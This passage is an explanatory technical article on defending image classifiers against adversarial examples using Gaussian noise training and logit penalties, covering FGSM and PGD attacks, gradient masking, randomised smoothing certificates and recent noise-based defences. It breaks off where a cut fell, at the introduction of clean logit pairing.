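# Zero-knowledge adversarial training: defending classifiers with Gaussian noise and logit penalties

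## Training a classifier against attacks it has not seen

Zero-knowledge adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. An attacker can change a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, yet a neural network that classified the original correctly will often get the altered copy wrong. The usual remedy is to generate such pictures during training and teach the network their true labels, which works within limits but takes a lot of computation. Zero-knowledge methods train on images with random Gaussian noise instead of attacked images, and most of them also penalise the raw scores from which the network computes its answer. *ZK-GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) named the approach, which is unrelated to the zero-knowledge proofs of cryptography.

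### From pixels to a loss

A classifier of this kind takes an image x and puts out one number for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, and the largest of them decides the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, giving class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

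Training usually measures how wrong these probabilities are with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.41. With logits of 20, 10 and 0, the prediction would be the same but the loss would be about 0.00005. A network can therefore keep lowering its loss on images it already classifies correctly by making its logits larger. A logit penalty discourages this.

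For each batch of training images, a forward pass computes the logits and the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, written θ. Training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and most attacks start from that gradient.

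Papers in this area often use four small datasets, each with ten classes. MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images at the same size, but they show clothes and have much more detail. SVHN contains colour photographs of digits from house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. To test whether a method scales, researchers usually use ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes.

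### Budgets and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a purely linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.1 raises the score by almost 4 if the average size of a weight is 0.05. The same ε changes the score more in larger images because the sum includes more pixels.

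A claim of robustness means little unless the defender specifies what the attacker may do. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to cause any wrong answer, but in a targeted attack it is to cause a particular one. The capability is set by a perturbation budget ε. The attacker may add any perturbation δ whose L∞ norm, the largest change to a single pixel, is at most ε. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Some black-box attackers can query the model and learn from its answers. The one assumed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) cannot, so it has to craft images on a different network and hope that they also fool the target model. Kannan and colleagues also acknowledge that the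 L∞ budget is a simplification for benchmarking. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign need not stay within it.

Budgets are hard to compare across papers because pixel scales differ. The standard MNIST budget is 0.3 when pixels run from 0 to 1. That equals 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 0.6 on the scale Liu and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 1 and is therefore twice as wide. This budget is large, nearly a third of the way from black to white, and is tolerable only because almost every MNIST pixel is close to black or white. Budgets above 0.5 on the 0–1 scale make the test meaningless because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Budgets for natural images are much smaller. The usual one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, or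 about 0.03.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument to a real network. The attacker runs one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

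Here y is the correct label. At a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, this single step made an undefended MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image to hold good across the whole budget. Where the loss surface curves, it does not, and projected gradient descent (PGD) copes by taking many small steps and measuring the gradient afresh before each:

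xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues start the search at a random point within the budget instead of at the image itself, so the attacker can run it again from another point. Each such run is called a restart, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Without the random start, the procedure is called the basic iterative method (BIM). On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

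The number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on the target network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) broke an undefended ImageNet network in a median of three steps at a budget of 4/255 (0–1 scale). Against defended networks, an attack can need thousands of steps on some images.

### Adversarial training and its cost

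Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as one problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights. Training handles the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the data. If training could push that average close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution. For every batch, the trainer attacks the current network, computes the weight gradient on the attacked images and updates the weights. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed.

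The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) still calls this approach the most reliable known defence. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the 0–1 pixel scale.

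PGD training takes more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch, while ten-step PGD needs 11 of each, according to *SORA* (2026). The 40 steps customary on MNIST bring it to 41. Kannan and colleagues used 53 workers with a GPU each, plus 17 servers to hold the parameters, for PGD training on ImageNet, and the run took about six days.

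Training on FGSM examples is much faster than training on PGD examples. On one graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 7.83 seconds per pass through the MNIST training set with FGSM and 110.85 seconds with PGD. But their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 98.79% of FGSM images and only 9.73% of PGD images with the same perturbation budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that the training loss on FGSM images can fall either because the network has become robust or because the loss surface has become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. In the second case, the network is training on harmless examples. The change can be abrupt. In one of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the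 network remained robust to FGSM.

### Full knowledge and zero knowledge

Liu and colleagues call adversarial training "full-knowledge" when the defender has to pick an attack and run it. Zero-knowledge training uses random perturbations instead. They apply the term to three methods. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, both from Kannan and colleagues, add a penalty on the logits, while Liu and colleagues' ZK-GanDef replaces the penalty with a second network.

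The plainest motive for training without adversarial examples is speed. Gaussian noise requires one random number per pixel, and each training step still takes one forward and one backward pass. Because the defence adds almost no computation, it should also be practical on datasets where PGD training needs a cluster. The remaining motive is independence from any one attack, since a network trained without attacks at least cannot overfit to one. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, compared existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole, in which closing one hole leaves others open.

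Saving compute is still a motive for using noise, but a weaker one now that other methods also need little compute. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, put adversarial training at around nine times the arithmetic of ordinary training, and give that as a reason to look at noise again. However, one fast method in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) trains a CIFAR-10 network in about half an hour and keeps 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method that needs no pixel gradients and takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps.

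The argument from independence is weaker than it looks because most of the evidence for it comes from networks trained on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks, and their CIFAR-10 network did about as well against a different attack loss (46.8%) as against 20-step PGD (45.8%). Liu and colleagues concede that their own tests show no such weakness in PGD-trained networks, but point to stronger attacks that may appear later. Training a network without knowledge of an attack also doesn't by itself make the network resistant to that attack, so a zero-knowledge network's resistance to PGD has to be tested, and such tests are easy to get wrong.

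### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), which in practice puts it out of reach. Experimenters measure accuracy under attack instead: the share of images that survived one particular search. If the attack breaks an image, the image was breakable, and that settles it. If the image survives, it may be robust, or the attack may have missed. Accuracy under attack can therefore overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Mądry and colleagues showed how the figure shifts for a single MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale:

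| Attack | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Only the attacker's effort changes from row to row. Certification methods instead prove that some images are safe from attack, but *RobustBench* (2020) leaves them out of its rankings because their lower bounds on accuracy under attack are often far below the true value.

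A drop of six points between FGSM and the strongest PGD attack is mild. On other networks, almost all the apparent robustness can disappear, usually because of gradient masking, where the shape of the loss surface keeps gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget.

One dimension is enough to see it. Take a classifier whose only input is a single pixel x between 0 and 1. It answers "light" when x is above 0.55 and "dark" otherwise, and its loss varies smoothly with x. The image is x = 0.47, correctly "dark", and the budget is 0.1. The gradient of the loss points upward, FGSM moves the pixel to 0.57, and the answer flips. Now put a staircase in front of the classifier, a device from Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*:

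h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

The staircase rounds x up to the next of c levels. With c = 10, every value above 0.4 and up to 0.5 reaches the classifier as 0.5, so the loss is flat around the image. The gradient at 0.47 is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the original pixel, which is still classified correctly. The image passes this test even though an adversarial example still exists at 0.57, which the staircase rounds up to 0.6 and the classifier labels "light". The staircase also moves the boundary closer to the image, from 0.55 to 0.5, so the "defended" model has more adversarial examples within the budget than the plain one.

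With one pixel, an attacker could try values until the answer changed, but 784 pixels have too many combinations to try. The attacker can instead run FGSM on the smooth classifier and feed the result (0.57 in the one-pixel example) to the staircase classifier. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the general method, in which the attacker trains a smooth substitute for the defended model, then attacks that model with adversarial examples made for the substitute.

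Goodfellow counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction as masking, whether or not the defender intended them to be. In defences that act on logits, masking can arise in the softmax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the example of a saturated softmax, where one class has nearly all the probability and numerical error can reduce both loss and gradient to zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does not hinder them, but one rounded to zero gives them no direction to step in.

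*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking for gradient masking by confirming that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that attacks reach 100% success once the budget is large enough. White-box attacks should also do at least as well as transfer attacks, because an attacker who has the parameters can do anything that one without them can. Tramèr and colleagues found the reverse in an ImageNet network trained on single-step adversarial examples. At a budget of 16/256 on the 0–1 scale, single-step images made from the network's own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, while images transferred from an undefended network produced 36.3%.

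## Gaussian noise alone: what it teaches a network

Researchers trained networks on noisy inputs to improve accuracy on new data some twenty years before adversarial examples became a concern. With fresh noise added to every input on every pass, the network never receives exactly the same input twice, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits Sietsma and Dow with demonstrating the benefit in 1991 and derives how the noise changes the loss. The derivation also helps explain why noise alone is a weak defence.

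### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Write ℓ(x) for the loss on image x with the weights held fixed, and let ξ be the noise, with an independent draw for each pixel, mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion to second order gives

ℓ(x + ξ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ · ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Training averages this over many draws. Each ξᵢ averages to zero, so the first-order term drops out. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero for two different pixels and to σ² for a pixel paired with itself, which leaves

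E[ℓ(x + ξ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ²

Training on noisy images is therefore roughly the same as training on clean ones with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. The term that dropped out contains the gradient, which FGSM exploits. The small changes in loss cancel when the signs of the ξᵢ are random, but they add up when an attacker chooses every sign to match the gradient.

The curvature penalty can be negative, since a loss surface can bend downwards as well as upwards. Bishop showed that, near the minimum of the total loss, the terms responsible for this cancel to the same order in σ². For a network with a single output p, trained with the cross-entropy loss, the penalty that remains is

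(σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂p/∂xᵢ)² / (p(1 − p))

averaged over the data. It is never negative, and it is small when the output changes slowly as the pixels change. In this sense noise teaches a network to be smooth.

A linear logistic model has the score s = w·x + b and the output p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its output changes with pixel i at the rate p(1 − p)wᵢ, so the penalty becomes

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), this is weight decay, the standard penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The factor is 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.01 for one that the model classifies with 99% confidence. Noise therefore has most effect on the images closest to the boundary and almost none on those the model already finds easy.

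Defences on MNIST use σ of 0.3 to 0.5 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which is too large for a second-order expansion to be accurate. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect without assuming small noise. The network learns the convolution of the target function with the noise density, which is a blurred copy of the correct labels. They also point out that training needs many more samples, because the network can only learn the blurred target by averaging over the noise.

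### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A linear score also shows how far noise of a given size falls short of an attack of the same size. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of d pixels and that every weight has the size a, with either sign. Noise with standard deviation σ adds d independent terms to the score, each with standard deviation σa. Independent variances add, so the score typically moves by

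σ · a · √d

In an L∞ attack with a budget of ε, all d effects have the same sign, and the score moves by

ε · a · d

When σ = ε, the attack is √d times stronger than the noise. This ratio is 28 for MNIST (d = 784) and about 55 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072, from 32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

With weights of 0.05 and ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, an attack on an MNIST image moves the score by 3.9, while noise typically moves it by 0.14. If the correct answer leads by 1, noise would have to shift the score by seven standard deviations to overturn it, which practically never happens, but an attacker needs only about a quarter of the allowed perturbation. A classifier can therefore be right on essentially every noisy copy of an image and still be wrong on an attacked copy.

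The noise and the attack in this comparison have about the same Euclidean length, ε√d, and differ only in direction. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, including the gradient. Increasing the noise cannot compensate for this. To move the score as far as an attack with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, σ would have to be 8.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it would have to be about 1.7.

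In practice the weights are never all equal, and the general ratio of attack to noise is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the root of the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one pixel, to √d, when the weight is spread evenly. The noise penalty acts on ‖w‖₂, and for a fixed ‖w‖₂ an even spread maximizes ‖w‖₁. Noise therefore does not discourage an even spread, even though that is the arrangement most vulnerable to an L∞ attack. It does encourage a larger Euclidean distance between images and the boundary. Deep networks are not linear, so √d is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, but the measurements below agree with it in direction.

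### Noise as a defence, and the attack that broke it

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Gaussian augmentation as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, and leaves it easy to fool in the others. They argued that noise would cover many directions and teach the network to lose confidence gradually with distance from the data. They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 on the 0–1 scale. They also capped each unit's output (a "bounded ReLU") so that a perturbation could not keep growing from layer to layer.

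The √d calculation shows the weak point of the argument. In 784 dimensions, even ten random directions are all likely to be nearly perpendicular to the single direction an attacker would choose.

The test results still looked encouraging. With the defence, a white-box FGSM attack needed a perturbation more than twice as large, relative to the image, to change the prediction (0.44 against 0.20). On MNIST, noise raised accuracy from 94.5% to 98.5% on images transferred from a different network, made with FGSM at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on transferred FGSM images from 51.6% to 60.0%, but the defended network did slightly worse than the undefended one on images from a stronger iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner (76.6% against 77.8%). All the accuracy figures for iterative attacks came from transferred images.

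Four months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its published description and ran that same attack on it directly, without modification. The attack looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), 0)

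The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive until class t has the largest logit, and a binary search sets c, which balances the two terms. Because the attack works on logits, a saturated softmax does not remove its gradient.

It succeeded on all of the first 1,000 test images in each dataset. That alone proves little, because the attack has no fixed budget and can keep enlarging the perturbation until the answer changes. The mean L2 distance it needed is more informative:

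| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise pushed the nearest adversarial example that the attack could find 30% further away in Euclidean distance on MNIST and 18% further on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts a gain in Euclidean distance, but this one was small, and the bounded ReLU added almost nothing to it. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that a successful attack would have to be visible, but Carlini and Wagner found the perturbations no easier to see than those that fool an undefended network.

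### White-box and transferred attacks on noise-trained networks

The L∞ results are worse. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) mainly studied noise combined with penalties on the outputs, which changes the results considerably. But they also trained MNIST networks with noise alone. They attacked these networks using 40-step PGD from a random start, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. One version of the attack raised the cross-entropy loss, and the other used Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits directly. They also tested the networks on adversarial images transferred from a network trained in the ordinary way.

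| Training | No attack | White-box PGD, cross-entropy | White-box PGD, logit loss | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 80.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% | 19.6% | 89.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.7 | 99.1% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.9% | 9.3% | 83.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 96.8% |

Noise training is within about seven points of adversarial training in the last column, but about eighty points behind in the white-box columns. These figures are consistent because each is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the lowest figure in a row is the tightest bound. For the noise-trained networks, that bound is between 1% and 14%. The gradient attacks worked, so gradient masking is not an issue here.

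The linear model suggests why the transferred images did so little. The attacker takes the sign of each pixel's change from the weights v of a substitute network, so the score of the target network, with weights w, moves by ε · Σᵢ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ). If the two networks' weights have the same sign at every pixel, the attack has full strength. If the signs match for 60% of equally weighted pixels, the other 40% push the score back and a fifth of the effect remains. If the signs match no more often than chance, the perturbation acts on the target like random noise, which the target was trained to tolerate. Noise training changes the target's weights and probably makes their signs match an ordinary network's less often, but an attacker with the target's own gradient can still find the directions that move its score.

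Shafahi and colleagues attribute the small white-box gain mostly to a wider gap between the logit of the correct class and the others. The gradients an attacker uses to close that gap shrink only slightly. Longer training helps a little, as the warning from Reed and colleagues suggests. With σ = 0.5, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 5.2% after 100,000 iterations to 11.2% after 400,000. Stronger noise helps only up to a point, and at σ = 1.0 accuracy falls both with and without an attack.

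### A proof from noisy votes

A network that copes well with noise can nevertheless serve as the raw material for a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The technique, randomised smoothing, does not ask the network f for its answer on the image x itself. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the class that f chooses most often. Earlier work had established guarantees for such a vote, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible. Suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

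R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the outcome of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noise. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. As long as δ is short compared with σ, the new cloud covers mostly the same points as the old one, and f gives the same answers at those points. In the two-class case, the network that loses the most votes for class A is one whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Even there, the share of votes for A falls only to

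Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it to 50%, where A loses its majority. The argument requires no assumptions about f, so it covers networks of any size and attacks not yet invented. Training on noise matters because the guarantee is useful only if p_A is high, and an ordinary network misclassifies too many noisy copies. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single answer from the noise-trained network.

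Certifying a radius takes a lot of computation at test time. The defender can't compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they have to estimate it from noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound. If all n copies receive the same label and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). This gives a radius of 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000. Each copy takes a full forward pass, so going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times the computation and makes the radius about two and a half times as large.

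On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the following shares of test images at each radius. The last column converts each radius into the L∞ budget it fully covers.

| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | L∞ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

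A perturbation that changes every pixel by ε has an L2 norm of ε√d, so a radius R covers the whole L∞ budget only if ε is at most R/√d. For a 224×224 ImageNet image with three colour channels, √d is 388, and the radius of 0.5 covers a change of about a third of one grey level per pixel. A budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, and the standard budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would require radii of 8.4 and 1.74.

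Cohen and colleagues showed that any perturbation longer than R would fool some network with the same vote shares, so the perturbations that a proof can rule out from the vote shares alone are exactly those in an L2 ball of radius R. They suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) report more recent certificates in *CEAR* for an ensemble of five networks. Each network trains on Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation, up to 50% above or below a common value. The method trains the networks to match a teacher network's softened class probabilities and uses no adversarial examples. At test time, the networks classify noisy inputs, and the method combines their outputs by taking a geometric median or by giving more weight to the networks that certify more images.

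On CIFAR-10, the best version of the ensemble certifies 51% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 1.0, while the best single smoothed network in the same tests certifies 38% and 15%. Both ensemble figures come from a version without varied noise levels, which help mainly at larger radii. At 1.75, a radius just large enough to cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the ensemble certifies 10% and the single network 3%. The strongest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Stalder and colleagues list without their own preprocessing keeps 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, but this is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the certified figures are lower bounds.

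Sadig and colleagues also attacked their networks with part of AutoAttack, which fooled the single noise-trained network far more often at the L∞ budgets tested than at the L2 budgets. On MNIST, the attacks succeeded on 12.2% of images with an L2 budget of 1.0 and on 99.8% with an L∞ budget of 0.2 (0–1 scale). On CIFAR-10, the rates were 33.2% for an L2 budget of 0.35 and 96.6% for an L∞ budget of 0.03.

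The ensemble brought the last figure down to 46.0%, but the comparison overstates its robustness. The attacker targeted one member of the ensemble at a time, and the test measured how often the resulting images fooled the whole ensemble, whereas an attacker with full knowledge would target the combined vote.

### Noise as one component among several

Three other defences from 2026 also add noise at test time, but they rely on individual noisy predictions and offer no certificate, which makes them hard to evaluate. Each forward pass draws new noise, which changes the gradient, so an ordinary PGD attack can fail simply because a direction computed for one draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step of the attack.

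Stalder and colleagues combine Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter, which smooths out noise but keeps edges sharp by replacing each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. They reason that noise will move an attacked image out of an adversarial region if the region is a thin filament, but not if it is a large blob. The filter pulls the image back towards natural pictures, which works if the region is far from the original image but fails if it comes close. They therefore expect each method to work in some cases where the other fails.

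They first tested the combination without adversarial training, on a standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale:

| Defence | No attack | L∞ attack | L∞ attack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The combination gains more than its parts' separate gains added together. But about half of the apparent gain, with or without the filter, disappears when the attacker averages over the noise. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.51, noise alone keeps 49.6%, so here too it protects much better in L2, the norm it suits.

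Stalder and colleagues then added the same preprocessing to adversarially trained networks. One network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.4% to 73.1%, or to 70.9% when the attack used EoT. Their largest model reached 74.3%, beating the previous best of 73.7% with about 35% of the training computation. With EoT it reached 73.0%, which removes the lead in accuracy but not the saving in computation. They suspect that the bilateral filter masks gradients to some extent. Under an attack they designed to get around masking, the unusually large gains at big budgets disappear, but a smaller gain remains.

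Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add structured noise inside the network. They train a small network on Fashion-MNIST, attack it, and record how the attacks change the activations of its second layer. From these changes they compute a covariance matrix, which describes the directions in which attacks move the activations and how the activations change together. They then freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with that covariance to the second layer's activations. The noise is strongest in the directions where the network needs protection, which plain pixel noise covers only by chance.

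This network kept 54% accuracy against AutoPGD, an iterative attack that sets its own step sizes, at a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. Accuracy was 26% with unstructured noise of the same total strength, and 37% with noise that had a separate strength for each activation but no correlations. Under Square, an attack that queries the model and uses no gradients, the advantage was much smaller and appeared only at the largest budgets. One would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from misleading gradient attacks.

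The network never trains on attacked images, but the covariance comes from an attack, so the method is only partly zero-knowledge. The attack is unnecessary, however. When Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from images with added Gaussian noise instead, accuracy under AutoPGD was 69% at a budget of 0.04, compared with 72% for the attack-based covariance, and 33% at 0.18, compared with 25%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how the network's layers respond to small disturbances in general.

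The highest figures come from a method that depends on adversarial training throughout. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts from an adversarially trained network and freezes all its weights. It inserts tiny adapter networks before each activation function, adding about 6% to the number of parameters, and trains only these, on adversarial examples and under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. At test time, the method adds noise to the image, applies a bilateral filter 50 times and makes one prediction. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, accuracy under a randomised version of AutoAttack rose from 47.0% for the original network to 76.1%, with 82.3% on clean images. In the same tests, the paper's reproduction of the noise-and-filter defence reached 59.4%.

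Noise alone contributed nothing to this gain. When Ye and colleagues only added noise to the frozen network's inputs, accuracy under attack fell to 39.0%. With the adapters it rose to 70.0%, and the filter added the remaining six points. But without the filter, and with the noise switched off at test time, the adapted network dropped to 37.4%, below the original network. The adapters evidently have not made the underlying classifier more robust, since the gain exists only while the inputs are random.

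That leaves open whether the randomness removes adversarial examples or hides them. Ye and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients from two noise draws on the same image. It averaged 0.43 with noise alone and 0.001 with the adapters. The adapters therefore made the gradients almost perpendicular, so an attacker has to average over many draws to find a direction that works for all of them. If the gradients are of similar length, a cosine of 0.001 means an attacker would need roughly 1,000 draws before the error in the average is as small as the average itself. Ye and colleagues tested up to 30. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, where it was still falling, while with the filter it levelled off at just under 80%.

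The Square attack, which needs no gradients, left the full system with 75.7% accuracy after up to 5,000 queries per image. This is the best evidence that part of the gain is real. The L2 test is less convincing. A PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 lowered the original network's accuracy by 24 points and the defended network's by 0.1 point. When an attack has so little effect, it is more likely that it failed to find adversarial examples than that there were none left to find, so the measured 76.1% is probably well above the system's robust accuracy.

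## Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

The logit penalty, the second ingredient of most zero-knowledge defences, came out of a control experiment. In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues were trying to improve PGD adversarial training. Their main proposal, adversarial logit pairing, trains on attacked images and adds a term that penalises differences between the logits of each attacked image and those of the original. To find out how much the term itself contributed, they also applied it to random pairs of ordinary training images, with no attacked images. Most such pairs show different classes, so there was little reason to expect a benefit, but in their tests the network resisted attacks on MNIST and SVHN nearly as well as an adversarially trained one.

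### From adversarial pairs to random pairs

Adversarial training gives an attacked picture of a cat the label "cat", but nothing in its loss tells the network that this picture is closer to one particular cat picture than to cats in general. Adversarial logit pairing adds that information. For a batch of m training images xᵢ and their attacked versions x′ᵢ, the loss is

J_adv + (λ/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x′ᵢ)‖₂²

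where J_adv is the cross-entropy loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, z(x) is the vector of logits for image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) drops the attacked images and compares the first half of the batch with the second:

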